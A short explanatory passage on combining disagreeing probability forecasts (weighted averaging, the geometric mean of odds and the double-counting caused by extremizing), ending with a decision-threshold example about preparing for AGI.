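When models disagree, forecasters should average their probabilities, weighting each model by how plausible it is, and publish the separate forecasts alongside the average. They should update the weights as evidence arrives. A chain of factual questions helps with this if the models predict different answers.

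Forecasts are hardest to pool when forecasters have different priors. If they agree on what the evidence means and differ only in their priors, the geometric mean of their odds in effect averages the priors and counts the shared evidence once. Extremizing the result, by moving it further from 50%, would count that evidence again. But no formula can determine whose prior deserves more weight, and forecasters' scores could show that only after many outcomes.

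A planner can instead check whether the choice of prior changes the decision. With a threshold of 10%, the forecasters at 20% and 60% both favour preparing for AGI, so the official only needs to decide how seriously to take the one at 2%.
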